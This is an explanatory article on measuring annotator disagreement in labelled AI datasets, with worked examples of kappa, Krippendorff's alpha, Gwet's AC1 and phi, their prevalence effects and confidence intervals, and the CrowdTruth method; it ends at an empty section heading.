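# Measuring annotator disagreement to reveal the range of interpretations in labelled datasets

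## Annotators, labels and the measurement of agreement

Annotator disagreement occurs when people label the same item differently. An item may be a sentence, an image or a sound clip, and the annotators who label it may be paid crowdworkers, students or subject experts. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems use these labels to train and test the systems. Researchers have long measured how much annotators agree to decide whether a dataset is good enough to use. More recent work uses the same labels to find which items people interpret in more than one way.

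### One comment, five answers

Suppose five annotators must label an online comment either "toxic" or "harmless", and three choose toxic while two choose harmless. Dataset creators usually take a majority vote and record only the label "toxic". A second comment that all five annotators called toxic gets the same label. Later users of the dataset cannot tell the two comments apart or find out whether the same two annotators also dissented together on other comments.

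Majority voting loses little information when disagreement comes from random slips. If a comment has one right answer, and each annotator misses it one time in ten independently of the others, a majority of five is wrong less than 1% of the time. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) defends voting on the grounds that infrequent, independent mistakes rarely fall on the same item. But if everyone reads carefully and the wider population is divided, the published label depends partly on who is on the panel. When 60% of possible annotators would call a comment toxic, a random panel of five returns "toxic" about 68% of the time and "harmless" the other 32%.

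*Jury Learning* (2022), a paper on training models with dissenting annotators' labels, cites an estimate that, on average, over a third of annotators disagree with any given toxicity label, even after correcting for random noise. The dissenters may also know the most about the subject. According to *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), annotators who belong to the group that a comment targets often disagree with the majority.

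*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a literature review, argues that majority voting typically defaults to a Western, white, male perspective. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) offers some support, citing a finding that merged labels agree disproportionately with white annotators. But it also cites studies of hate speech in which gender and education predicted little about people's answers, so it would be rash to assume in advance who the outvoted minority is.

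### How a labelled dataset is made

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) draws on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects, and divides annotation into four stages. A team first designs the task by selecting data, writing guidelines and deciding how large a piece of data each label should cover. It then recruits and trains annotators and collects their labels. Next, it assesses the quality of the labels. Finally, it either repairs them, by collecting new ones or discarding some, or settles on the final version, and majority voting usually happens at this point.

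Decisions in the first stage affect how much annotators will disagree. One interviewee had labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotyping, and the team decided to label longer stretches of text because this would raise agreement. As a result, a remark repeated five times in one exchange counted only once, although repetition adds to its effect on listeners.

A team cannot check its labels for correctness because there is no answer key. *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) explains why teams measure agreement instead. A labelling procedure cannot be trusted to give correct labels unless it gives the same results when repeated. The team has to repeat it with different people, since one person might remember the earlier answers. If people working independently from the same written instructions produce the same labels, the procedure appears repeatable.

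The inference holds only under certain conditions. Annotators must work separately, or they may agree because they discussed the items. They should come from a well-defined population, so that researchers know what assumptions the annotators shared before reading the guidelines. The test sample must also resemble the rest of the data. Teams revise the guidelines and test again until agreement is high enough, after which a single annotator may label the remaining data. A dataset with a good agreement score may therefore have only one person's label for many of its items.

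### Four measures of agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. Some of this agreement happens by chance. Two people choosing at random between two equally likely labels will agree about half the time, and with three such labels they will agree about a third of the time, so percent agreement favours schemes with fewer labels. Chance agreement also rises when one label is much more common than the others.

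Most agreement coefficients correct for chance with one formula, in which Aₒ is the observed agreement and Aₑ the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

The numerator is the agreement found beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means agreement below chance level. The coefficients differ in how they estimate Aₑ.

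Jacob Cohen's kappa, published in 1960, applies to two annotators and takes chance from each person's own habits. If p₁(k) and p₂(k) are the shares of items to which the first and second annotator gave label k, then Aₑ is the sum of p₁(k) × p₂(k) over all labels. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives a small example with two annotators, Meg and Owen, and ten items. The original values are 0 and 1, which can stand for harmless (H) and toxic (T):

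| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meg | H | T | H | H | H | H | H | H | T | H |
| Owen | T | T | T | H | H | T | H | H | H | H |

Meg and Owen agree on six of the ten items, so Aₒ = 0.6. Meg labelled two items "toxic" and Owen labelled four, so Aₑ = (0.2 × 0.4) + (0.8 × 0.6) = 0.56. Cohen's kappa is (0.6 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.091. Kappa is low because their 60% agreement is only slightly above the 56% expected if they had each labelled at random at these rates.

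Fleiss' kappa, from 1971, extends the idea to any number of annotators, m, provided every item has the same number of labels. It starts from pairs of annotators. If nₖ of them gave label k to an item, the agreement on that item is

Σₖ nₖ(nₖ − 1) / (m(m − 1))

which is the share of pairs who gave the same answer. For the comment that split five annotators three to two, this comes to (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4) = 0.4. Aₒ is the average of this figure over all items. For Aₑ, Fleiss pooled everyone's labels, squared each label's share of the pool and added up the squares. Meg and Owen together used "toxic" for 6 labels out of 20, so Aₑ = 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.02 / 0.42 = 0.048. In spite of the name it does not generalise Cohen's coefficient. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, trace it to an older measure, Scott's pi, and blame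 the shared name for much confusion in later papers.

Krippendorff's alpha counts disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between labels that different people gave to the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two labels in the data, regardless of item. With plain categories, a pair of labels scores 0 if they match and 1 if they do not. Meg and Owen differ on four items in ten, so Dₒ = 0.4. Their 20 labels, 6 of one category and 14 of the other, form 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs, of which 2 × 6 × 14 = 168 do not match. Dₑ is therefore 168 / 380 = 0.442, and α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ = 0.095.

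Alpha exceeds Fleiss' kappa here only because of a correction for small samples (the 19 in place of a second 20), and the gap shrinks as the data grow. Alpha is also close to Cohen's kappa, but they are different measures. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing agreement measures, calls them mathematically equivalent for two annotators with no missing labels. This table is a counterexample, because alpha estimates chance agreement from the two annotators' pooled labels, while Cohen's kappa uses each annotator's label frequencies separately.

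Researchers value alpha because it can be calculated when labels are missing and allows some disagreements to count for more than others. On a five-point scale, the disagreement between two ratings can be the square of the difference between them. Someone has to choose how to measure disagreement, and the choice affects the result. In a larger example from Krippendorff, with four annotators and twelve items, the same answers give an alpha of 0.743 if the values 1 to 5 are treated as names, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks and 0.849 if they are treated as points on an evenly spaced scale.

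### What counts as enough agreement

In research on language data, an agreement coefficient above 0.8 customarily counts as good reliability, and one between 0.67 and 0.8 permits tentative conclusions. Both cut-offs come from Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts in the social sciences. Jean Carletta introduced them to computational linguistics in 1996. Artstein and Poesio point out that Krippendorff's original wording about 0.67 was very cautious, and that he later described even 0.8 as "a pretty low standard". Medical researchers often use a more generous scale on which anything from 0.6 to 0.8 is "substantial", so a coefficient of 0.65 would be acceptable on that scale but too low for even tentative conclusions in research on language data.

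These cutoffs are conventions, not based on any calculation of the harm unreliable labels do. In Krippendorff's larger example, changing the distance function alone moves alpha across the 0.8 cutoff.

Agreement on toxicity labels tends to fall well short of either figure. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) collects several results: an alpha of 0.5 for comments on Wikipedia talk pages, an alpha of 0.38 among researchers who already knew the definition of hate speech, and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.25 for tweets rated on a four-point scale. These scores could mean that nobody has yet labelled toxicity properly, or that near-unanimity is the wrong standard for a question on which informed people differ. The choice between these conclusions depends on what agreement is supposed to prove.

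### Reliability and validity

Labels are reliable if other annotators following the same procedure would give the same answers, and valid if they capture what the task's designers meant to measure. Reliable labels can still be invalid. If the guidelines told annotators to mark every comment with a swear word as toxic, agreement would be nearly perfect, but friendly swearing would count as toxic and a politely worded threat would not. Artstein and Poesio make the same point with two witnesses who agree on a false account because they share a prejudice.

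Teams still neglect the well-known distinction between agreement and correctness. Several researchers told Harvey and colleagues in interviews that high agreement does not mean the labels are correct, but that they still aimed for it because outsiders expected to see it.

Low agreement is harder to interpret. On the textbook view, an unreliable procedure cannot yield correct labels, because if two annotators differ, at least one of them must be wrong or the scheme must be unsuitable. This assumes that each item has one correct label. Fleisig and colleagues reject that as a general assumption, because the task may be underspecified, or reasonable people who understand it fully may disagree. If a dataset is meant to record how a population judges a comment, a three-to-two split can be an accurate result. Reliability still matters in that case, but it means that repeating the annotation should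 produce the same split. A coefficient that compares individual labels does not test for this.

### Why annotators differ

A low agreement coefficient does not show why the labels differ. Researchers have proposed many lists of causes, and most of these causes fall into five categories.

The first is ambiguity, where the same person could reasonably read an item or a label in more than one way. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) gives the example of someone who, when asked whether everything is OK, replies "I'm just mad at my agent". An annotator who must label that reply yes or no can defend either choice.

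An unclear label set also causes disagreement, but better instructions can fix this. In a sentence that begins "Berlin decided", "Berlin" could be a location or an organisation. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) uses this example to show how guidelines cause unintended disagreement when they do not cover city names that stand for governments.

Annotators sometimes lack the knowledge they need to choose a label. Whether a comment containing a reclaimed slur is hateful depends on who wrote it, which the annotator may not be told. Annotators may also lack relevant background knowledge. Artstein describes a study of medical records in which people with medical training took phrases such as "possible early pneumonia" to express a greater likelihood than lay readers did. Because doctors had written the records for other doctors, the trained readers' interpretations were probably closer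 to what the writers meant.

Subjectivity remains even when annotators have all the relevant information, because the answer depends on their own values, experience or standards, such as how rude a remark must be to count as toxic.

The last cause is annotation error, where an annotator gives a label they would withdraw once they understood the item and the instructions. Harvey and colleagues' interviewees attributed most errors to tiredness or to shortcuts such as judging a text's sentiment by its keywords.

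Published lists classify the causes of annotator disagreement differently. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, sort causes by whether they lie in the data, the task or the annotator, and add that the causes interact, since a text can be clear under one set of labels and ambiguous under another. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) compares several earlier lists and notes that they overlap at the top level but differ in their finer categories, which tend to be specific to one task. Basic terms also vary. Harvey and colleagues use "ambiguity" only for instructions that leave the label open, and "impossibility" for items that contain too little information.

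Annotators can lose pay when managers confuse the causes of disagreement. Harvey and colleagues cite a study of managers who often treated all low-agreement labels as errors, and who rejected the work of large numbers of annotators without paying them. If the instructions had caused the disagreement, the next group would have disagreed just as much.

There is some direct evidence that error explains only part of the disagreement between annotators. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a dataset whose annotators also highlighted the words that justified their label. For posts on the border between "hateful" and "offensive", it compares pairs of annotators who chose different labels. In 58.2% of these pairs, the words both people highlighted made up more than half of the words either had highlighted, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. These annotators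 had evidently noticed the same things and weighed them differently. Error is still possible, since someone can highlight the right words and misremember how the guidelines define "hateful". Identifying the cause of a disagreement usually requires more information than the labels alone provide.

### Human label variation and perspectivism

Some researchers prefer to avoid the word "disagreement". Plank proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences in labelling, arguing that "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right. The term does not cover mistakes caused by inattention.

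Results from *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, support the objection. Its annotators reviewed their differing answers and could mark a difference as "orthogonal", meaning that they accepted the other answers as equally and simultaneously correct. Their original answers were identical for between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. When orthogonal answers and corrected errors were also counted as agreement, the figure was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining differences were subjective, and in those cases the annotators generally recognised that the other answers were based on a valid understanding of the comment.

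Perspectivism is the position that dataset makers should keep differing labels and use them, because several may be valid. Its supporters publish each annotator's labels separately and train models on the individual labels or on their distribution. The CrowdTruth scores are based on a similar idea and measure disagreement separately for items, labels and annotators.

Supporters of this position acknowledge that it has practical difficulties. Fleisig and colleagues warn that perspectivist methods will be little used until researchers can maintain data quality without discarding disagreement, because high agreement was also the main defence against careless or dishonest work. A partial remedy is to include control items on which nobody could reasonably disagree. Some teams also need a single answer whatever they believe about their data. Three people interviewed by Harvey and colleagues considered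 some of their items truly ambiguous but still had to supply one label for each.

The newer vocabulary has a drawback too. Calling a difference "variation" implies that both labels are plausible, but someone looking at a three-to-two split does not yet know that. "Disagreement" at least describes the split without assuming its cause.

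## How agreement coefficients behave and what they leave out

An agreement coefficient can be low because annotators disagree about many items, or because nearly all the items deserve the same label. The coefficient alone does not distinguish these causes, so it does not show how many items people interpret in more than one way.

### One disagreement in a hundred

Suppose two annotators label 100 comments. Both choose "harmless" for 98 comments, both choose "toxic" for one, and they split on the last. The observed disagreement is Dₒ = 1/100 = 0.01. Between them they used "harmless" 197 times and "toxic" 3 times, so two labels drawn at random from the 200 differ with probability

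Dₑ = (2 × 197 × 3) / (200 × 199) = 0.0297

and α = 1 − 0.01/0.0297 = 0.66.

Now suppose both annotators had called the one toxic comment harmless. They still agree on 99 comments and split on one, but the pool now holds 199 harmless labels and a single toxic one. Dₑ becomes (2 × 199 × 1) / (200 × 199) = 0.01, the same as Dₒ, and alpha is 0. Cohen's kappa also drops from 0.66 to 0. With a more even mix of comments, the same single split gives an alpha close to 1:

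| Both "harmless" | Both "toxic" | Split | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49 | 1 | 99% | 0.98 |
| 98 | 1 | 1 | 99% | 0.66 |
| 99 | 0 | 1 | 99% | 0 |

This is called a prevalence effect, because the coefficient depends on how common each label is. It makes alpha a poor measure of how widely interpretations spread, since alpha varies across the three datasets even though the annotators differ on exactly one comment in each. A team could also raise alpha without settling any disagreement. If it added ten plainly toxic comments to the dataset in the last row and both annotators labelled them toxic, alpha would rise from 0 to 0.95.

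Cohen's kappa can also be higher when annotators have different thresholds for applying a label, even if they agree on the same number of items. Meg and Owen, the two annotators in the earlier ten-item example, had a kappa of 0.091 when Meg used "toxic" twice and Owen used it four times. If each had used it three times and they had still agreed on six items, kappa would have been 0.048. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, object to kappa partly for this reason, since a systematic difference between annotators is evidence of unreliability.

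### Other anomalies

*Let's Agree to Disagree* (Checco, Roitero and colleagues, 2017) lists eight faults in existing measures, selected from a longer catalogue. One is the familiar problem that percent agreement gives credit for guessing. (The paper puts chance agreement on a ten-point scale at 1%, but the correct figure is 10%, since 10 of the 100 possible pairs of ratings match.) The other seven concern alpha, and several are versions of the prevalence effect.

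If two annotators use the same single label for every item, Dₒ and Dₑ are both 0 and alpha is undefined. Alpha also barely changes as annotators approach that point. Suppose they label 100 comments and, on each one, either agree on "harmless" or split. Alpha is −0.05 with ten splits, −0.005 with two and 0 with one, so removing nine-tenths of the disagreement raises it by only 0.05.

The balance of the labels also matters when agreement is lower. Two annotators who agree on 80 out of 100 comments get an alpha of 0.60 if they label 40 of those 80 toxic and 40 harmless, but −0.11 if they label all 80 harmless.

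Alpha can differ between two sets of labels even when annotators disagree equally often in both. For example, five annotators label two comments, and each comment gets four votes one way and one the other, so 60% of annotator pairs agree. If the majority says "harmless" both times, alpha is −0.125. If the majority says "harmless" for one comment and "toxic" for the other, alpha is 0.28.

Some items on the list are more damaging than others. Multiplying a dataset by ten, with the same proportions of agreement and disagreement, lowers alpha slightly, from 0.473 at 40 items to 0.467 at 400. The small-sample correction causes this drop, which is too small to matter. In another case, 50 of 60 comments are truly toxic. One annotator marks all 60 toxic, and another marks only 40 toxic, all of them correctly. Each is right about 50 comments, yet alpha is −0.19, below the 0 expected from random labelling.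 Checco and colleagues treat this as honest work scoring worse than guesswork. But an annotator could mark all 60 toxic without reading any of them, so a low coefficient is defensible.

### Phi and polarised ratings

Checco and colleagues propose a replacement called Φ (phi) for ratings on a numerical scale. Φ measures how tightly each item's ratings gather around their mean, rather than comparing disagreement within items to the variety of labels across the whole dataset.

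The calculation begins by rescaling all ratings to run from 0 to 1. It then fits a Beta distribution to the ratings of each item. This is a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 that can be flat, bell-shaped, piled up at one end or U-shaped. Two numbers, a and b, determine the curve, and they can be rewritten as a mean and a precision:

μ = a / (a + b),  p = a + b

Each item has its own mean, but all the items share one precision. The software searches for the means and the common precision that best explain all the ratings together. Finally, it converts the precision to a scale from −1 to 1:

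Φ = 1 − 2^(1 − p/2)

Random answering would produce a flat curve, with a = b = 1, so the precision p is 2 and Φ is 0. Higher precision gives a positive Φ, and when Φ is above 0.5, the curve is bell-shaped. Unlike the standard deviation, precision allows for the limited room that ratings have to spread near the ends of a scale. For example, ratings with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.22 have the same level of agreement, Φ = 0.5, as ratings with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.18.

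A negative Φ means the ratings are more dispersed than random answers. If an item's mean rating is near the middle of the scale, the curve is then U-shaped, with ratings gathered at both ends and few between. Checco and colleagues interpret this as polarisation. A mildly negative value can also come from ratings that pile up at one end and tail off towards the other, so it helps to look at the ratings before concluding that annotators are split into two groups.

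Φ is close to 1 for both of the lopsided 100-comment datasets above, and it is 0.15 for both versions of the four-to-one example. However, these examples use two-valued labels, for which the paper recommends percent agreement or Cohen's kappa. It advises using Φ only with at least five annotators and a scale of at least five points. Outside those limits, Φ can be badly misleading. For example, two annotators answering yes or no at random received a Φ of 0.73, with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 0.88.

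Sharing one precision value across items is a bigger problem for finding disputed items. In one simulation with 17 documents, one document's ratings would have produced a U-shaped curve if fitted alone. The other 16 showed clear agreement, so the model treated that document as an outlier and returned an overall Φ of 0.77. Fitting each item separately would avoid this, but a handful of ratings is too few to fit a stable curve.

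Checco and colleagues also tried the measures on real ratings of how clear the instructions were for 7,100 crowdsourcing tasks, with five annotators per task. As they included more tasks, percent agreement stayed level, alpha fell and Φ rose. Nobody knew the true level of consensus, so the test shows that the measures diverge in practice but not which is right.

### Agreement and reliability

Krippendorff defends alpha as a measure of reliability, not of agreement for its own sake. *Agreement and Information in the Reliability of Coding* (2011) argues that when labels vary little, the data contain little information about whether the labelling process is reliable. It proposes supplementing alpha with separate measures of that information, comparable to the power of a statistical test.

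On this view, an alpha of 0 is the right result for the dataset where the annotators agreed that 99 comments were harmless and split on one. They never agreed that a comment was toxic. They may be able to recognise toxic comments, but these labels provide no evidence that they can. The remedy is a better sample. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to measuring agreement with a text-analysis program, requires the test items to represent the diversity of what the researchers are studying.

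This is a good defence of using alpha to test a labelling procedure, but it also shows why alpha is the wrong tool for studying interpretations. The same guide counts differing interpretations of a document as a source of unreliability, along with ambiguous instructions and unusual prejudices. Describing those interpretations requires knowing how the answers to each item are distributed, regardless of the answers to other items.

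The measures suit different questions. Percent agreement is the probability that two annotators give an item the same label. Alpha indicates how well the labels distinguish items in a way other annotators would reproduce. Φ describes how closely the ratings cluster around each item's own centre.

Kilem Gwet's AC1 is meant to correct for chance agreement while avoiding the prevalence effect. James describes it as more stable than kappa when one label dominates. It uses the same general formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For two labels, that estimate is 2p(1 − p), where p is the overall share of one label. As that label becomes nearly universal, expected agreement approaches 0 in AC1 but 1 in alpha. AC1 is 0.99 for both lopsided datasets.

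AC1 can be high even when annotators do not read the comments. If two annotators each label a random 95% of comments "harmless", they agree on about 90% of comments and get an AC1 of about 0.90, while alpha is close to 0. A high AC1 is therefore reassuring only if a team has other reasons to believe its annotators paid attention.

Some experimental evidence counts against the older coefficients. *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* compared seven measures over 384 rating sessions, each with two raters and 100 pairs of ratings. Percent agreement predicted the observed reliability best, with an r² of 0.84, although it overestimated reliability by 13 percentage points on average. Scott's pi, Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha predicted it worst, with an r² of 0.312.

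How much this counts against alpha depends on what "reliability" means. *Do not force agreement* (2016), a reply to Krippendorff, argues that reliability coefficients indicate agreement between coders and that he arbitrarily redefined the term. Whichever definition is used, the choice of coefficient can have large practical effects. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) cites a study in which 20 coefficients gave significantly different results on the same datasets.

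### Which items and which labels

Alpha's ingredients are more useful than alpha itself for locating disagreement. Observed disagreement is a weighted average over items:

Dₒ = Σᵤ (mᵤ / n) × Dᵤ

Here Dᵤ is the average disagreement between pairs of annotators on item u, mᵤ is the number of labels that item received, and n is the total number of labels, counting only items with at least two. Ranking items by Dᵤ shows where people differed. In Krippendorff's twelve-item example, four annotators gave the sixth item four different labels, and this item accounts for half of the observed disagreement. Removing that item raises alpha from 0.74 to 0.86 (Hughes, 2021, *krippendorffsalpha*).

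Researchers can see which labels people confuse in the coincidence matrix, the table used to calculate Krippendorff's alpha. It pairs each label on an item with every other label on the same item, in both orders. Each pair counts as 1/(m − 1), where m is the number of labels on the item, so every label contributes 1 to the total. Matching pairs go on the diagonal and mismatches elsewhere.

Hayes and Krippendorff give a matrix for 40 newspaper articles about an election. Five annotators rated how each article portrayed the challenger, from 0 (sure loser) through 1 (somewhat competitive) and 2 (competitive) to 3 (likely winner). Some ratings are missing.

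| Rating | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.33 | 8.83 | 0.83 | 0 | 42 |
| 1 | 8.83 | 25.33 | 13.17 | 0.67 | 48 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 13.17 | 35.83 | 6.17 | 56 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.67 | 6.17 | 6.17 | 13 |

About 95% of the disagreement is between neighbouring ratings. The most frequent mismatch is between 1 and 2, but these are also the most common ratings, and random pairing would have produced even more such mismatches (17.01). Mismatches between 2 and 3, however, occur more often than expected by chance (6.17 against 4.61). When one annotator called the challenger a likely winner, another annotator's rating of the same article was as likely to be "competitive" as "likely winner". The annotators apparently had no shared idea of where "competitive" ends, which a team could try to fix in the guidelines.

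### How the distance function moves the disagreement

With numerical or ranked labels, where the disagreement lies also depends on the distance function. Nominal distance is 1 for any mismatch. Interval distance is the squared difference between two ratings. Krippendorff's ordinal distance adds up the frequencies of all the ranks from one rating to the other, halving those of the two end ranks, and squares the sum. For ratings 1 and 2 in the election data, this is (48/2 + 56/2)² = 2,704. For ratings 2 and 3 it is only (56/2 + 13/2)² = 1,190, because few annotators used rating 3.

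The table below shows the average disagreement between pairs of annotators for five of the articles:

| Article | Ratings | Nominal | Ordinal | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1, 2, 2, 2 | 0.50 | 1,352 | 0.50 |
| 14 | 3, 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.60 | 714 | 0.60 |
| 29 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 0.67 | 1,803 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 1, 0, 2, 1 | 0.83 | 3,145 | 1.33 |
| 18 | 1, 2, 3, 3 | 0.83 | 3,342 | 1.83 |

The ordinal values are large only because of their units, which cancel when alpha divides observed by expected disagreement. The order of the articles matters, and it changes with the distance used. Article 14 is more disputed than article 13 by nominal distance but only about half as disputed by ordinal distance. Articles 7 and 18 tie on nominal distance, but article 18 is much more disputed by interval distance because two of its pairs are two points apart.

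For the whole dataset, alpha is 0.48 with nominal distance and 0.76 with either ordinal or interval distance. Much of the disagreement is therefore about small differences of degree. A drawback of ordinal distance for studying individual items is that an article's score can change when the ratings of other articles change. The name is also ambiguous, because the ordinal distance that Hughes lists treats neighbouring ranks as equally far apart, making it the same as interval distance, so a report of "ordinal alpha" should state the formula.

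### Vote share and entropy

The simplest description of a single item is its response distribution, the share of annotators who chose each label. Two common summaries of it do not depend on other items at all. Vote share is the proportion who chose the most popular label. Entropy uses all the proportions:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

where pₖ is the share of annotators who chose label k. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when two labels divide the annotators equally, and it is higher still when more labels share the votes evenly.

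Suppose five annotators can call a comment harmless, rude or toxic. If three choose one label and two choose another, the vote share is 0.6 and the entropy is 0.97. If three choose one label and the other two split between the remaining labels, the vote share is still 0.6, but the entropy rises to 1.37 because it depends on how the dissenting votes are distributed.

An item can have higher entropy than another but weaker evidence of competing interpretations. With ten annotators, a five-to-five split has an entropy of 1 bit. If six choose one label and the other four each choose a different one, the entropy is 1.77 bits. Yet the even split looks more like two established readings, while the scattered votes look more like a majority reading with some mistakes or an unclear label set. The share of votes for the most common label reverses the ranking, with the even split (0.5) counted as more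 contested than the scattered votes (0.6). Both measures also ignore the distance between labels, so a split between 1 and 2 on a five-point scale gets the same score as a split between 1 and 5. It is best to keep the full distribution and use these measures only for sorting items.

Neither measure gives much information about the wider population when few people have labelled each item. If 60% of possible annotators would call a comment toxic, a random panel of five is unanimous about 9% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0. If 90% would call it toxic, at least one of the five disagrees 41% of the time. After a three-to-two vote, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of the population that would choose the majority label is 15% to 95%. With 60 votes out of 100, it is about 50% to 70%.

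James recommends reporting how dispersed the labels are alongside agreement coefficients. A team might publish alpha to show how reproducible its labelling procedure is, and the distribution of labels for each item to show where annotators disagreed.

### Confidence intervals for coefficients

A coefficient calculated from a sample of items also needs a confidence interval, because another sample would have given a different value. The usual method is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new dataset of the same size from the original, allowing repeated items, and recalculates the coefficient each time. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

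In the 100-comment example, the alpha of 0.66 depends on a single item, the one comment that both annotators called toxic. A random sample of 100 comments drawn with replacement from the original 100 misses that comment about 37% of the time, and alpha is then zero, slightly negative or undefined.

For the election articles, Hayes and Krippendorff drew 10,000 samples of rating pairs and obtained an interval from 0.71 to 0.81 around the ordinal alpha of 0.76. They estimated a 95% probability that the true value was below 0.8 and about a 1% probability that it was below 0.7. This is more informative than saying that 0.76 falls short of a cutoff.

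Some of these intervals are too narrow, though. In simulations by Hughes, a bootstrap that Krippendorff recommended in 2016 gave "95%" intervals that in some cases contained the true value only 74% of the time. Hughes preferred to redraw whole items while holding expected disagreement fixed, which gave an interval from 0.46 to 1.00 for Krippendorff's twelve-item example. But Hughes later found that this method also fails with small samples, because expected disagreement varies from sample to sample (*Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient*, 2022).

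The replacement is a jackknife, which leaves out one item at a time and estimates uncertainty from the resulting changes in alpha. With a slightly different estimate of alpha, it gives an interval from 0.23 to 0.95 for the same twelve items. On the scale common in medical research, that interval runs from "fair" to "near-perfect" agreement. The jackknife intervals came close to 95% coverage in simulations with numerical data. Hughes could not test their coverage for plain categories, because alpha has no precisely defined true value for such data.

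The same simulations showed that the usual estimate of alpha is too low when there are few items, and that having many annotators does not make up for it. The error reached nearly 10% with 16 items and four annotators, and about 30% with four items and 16 annotators.

Labelling more items does not guarantee a precise kappa either. According to AgreeStat, Gwet's company, two annotators can label any number of items and still produce a pattern of labels that gives kappa a standard error above 0.3. In that worst case, a 95% interval would be more than one point wide. All these methods redraw items but keep the same annotators, so even a narrow interval does not show how a different group would have answered.

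## How CrowdTruth scores annotators, items and labels

CrowdTruth, a method from researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, IBM and Google, scores every annotator, item and label separately and uses each kind of score to adjust the others. This helps separate disagreement caused by an unclear item, an unclear label or a careless annotator, which neither an agreement coefficient nor an item's response distribution can distinguish.

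### Origins in medical text

Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty developed CrowdTruth while making a dataset for relation extraction, in which software reads a sentence that mentions two things and identifies the relation stated between them, such as a drug treating a disease. The work began in a machine-reading programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, and continued with medical text.

An earlier version of the medical task used experts. Aroyo and Welty (2013), in *Harnessing Disagreement in Crowdsourcing a Relation Extraction Gold Standard*, report that raising kappa above 0.60 took eight months, and ten pages of instructions for only five relations. Experts argued vehemently for conflicting interpretations, and the compromises sometimes satisfied nobody. Yet the same differences did not seem to change what people understood from a medical article or a news story. Aroyo and Welty began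 to suspect that requiring agreement made the task artificial. They proposed that disagreement is "not noise, but signal", because it can show that a sentence is ambiguous or a relation's meaning is vague.

To test this, they gave the task to crowdworkers with brief instructions. In the final experiments, 15 people labelled each sentence and could tick any of 12 relations, "none" or "other". Most of the workers probably did not know how the two medical terms were related, so they had to judge from the sentence's wording.

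*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) illustrates the idea with two sentences about antibiotics and typhus. One states that antibiotics are the first-line treatment for typhus, and every annotator chose "treats". The other reports that people used DDT to control the insects that spread typhus when antibiotics were in short supply during the Second World War, and the answers were a mix of "treats" and "prevents". A reader can infer from the second sentence that antibiotics treat typhus, since otherwise the shortage would not have mattered, but a more literal reader will find no clear relation between the two terms. The disagreement shows that this sentence is a weaker example of "treats", which is useful to know before training software on it.

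Aroyo and Welty also make the broader claim that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative" and most closely related to agreement and consensus. People can use the scores without accepting this claim. The scores measure how far people's answers overlap, so someone who believes that every sentence has exactly one correct interpretation could use them to find sentences that people often misread. The scores cannot prove the claim either, because people also disagree when some of them are wrong.

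### The triangle of disagreement

Aroyo and Welty based the scores on the triangle of reference, a diagram that C. K. Ogden and I. A. Richards published in 1923. Its corners are a sign, the thing it refers to, and the person who interprets the sign. In CrowdTruth, the item is the sign, the annotator is the interpreter, and the labels are the things the item might refer to. Later CrowdTruth papers call this the triangle of disagreement.

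A problem with a sentence, an annotator or a relation affects the other two, but it leaves a recognisable pattern. *Crowdsourcing Ground Truth for Medical Relation Extraction* (Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty, 2017) describes the pattern for each. If a sentence is unclear, its annotators will tend to disagree with each other. A careless annotator will disagree with other people on most sentences. If a relation is unclear, people will disagree about when to apply it throughout the dataset.

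The relations "causes" and "side effect" show how a label can be unclear. One of Aroyo and Welty's sentences reports that patients with severe kidney failure showed signs of a skin and tissue disease after receiving gadolinium agents, which doctors use in medical scans. Some annotators chose "side effect" and others "causes". Formally, "causes" means that one thing is sufficient to produce the other, while "side effect" means only that a drug may produce a condition. But most experts could not tell which relation a given sentence expressed. Rewriting this sentence would not solve the problem, because annotators would still confuse the two labels in other sentences.

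Researchers can see these patterns only if several people label each item and each person labels several items. If each person labelled only one item, researchers couldn't tell a careless annotator from a careful one who found that item confusing.

### Turning answers into vectors

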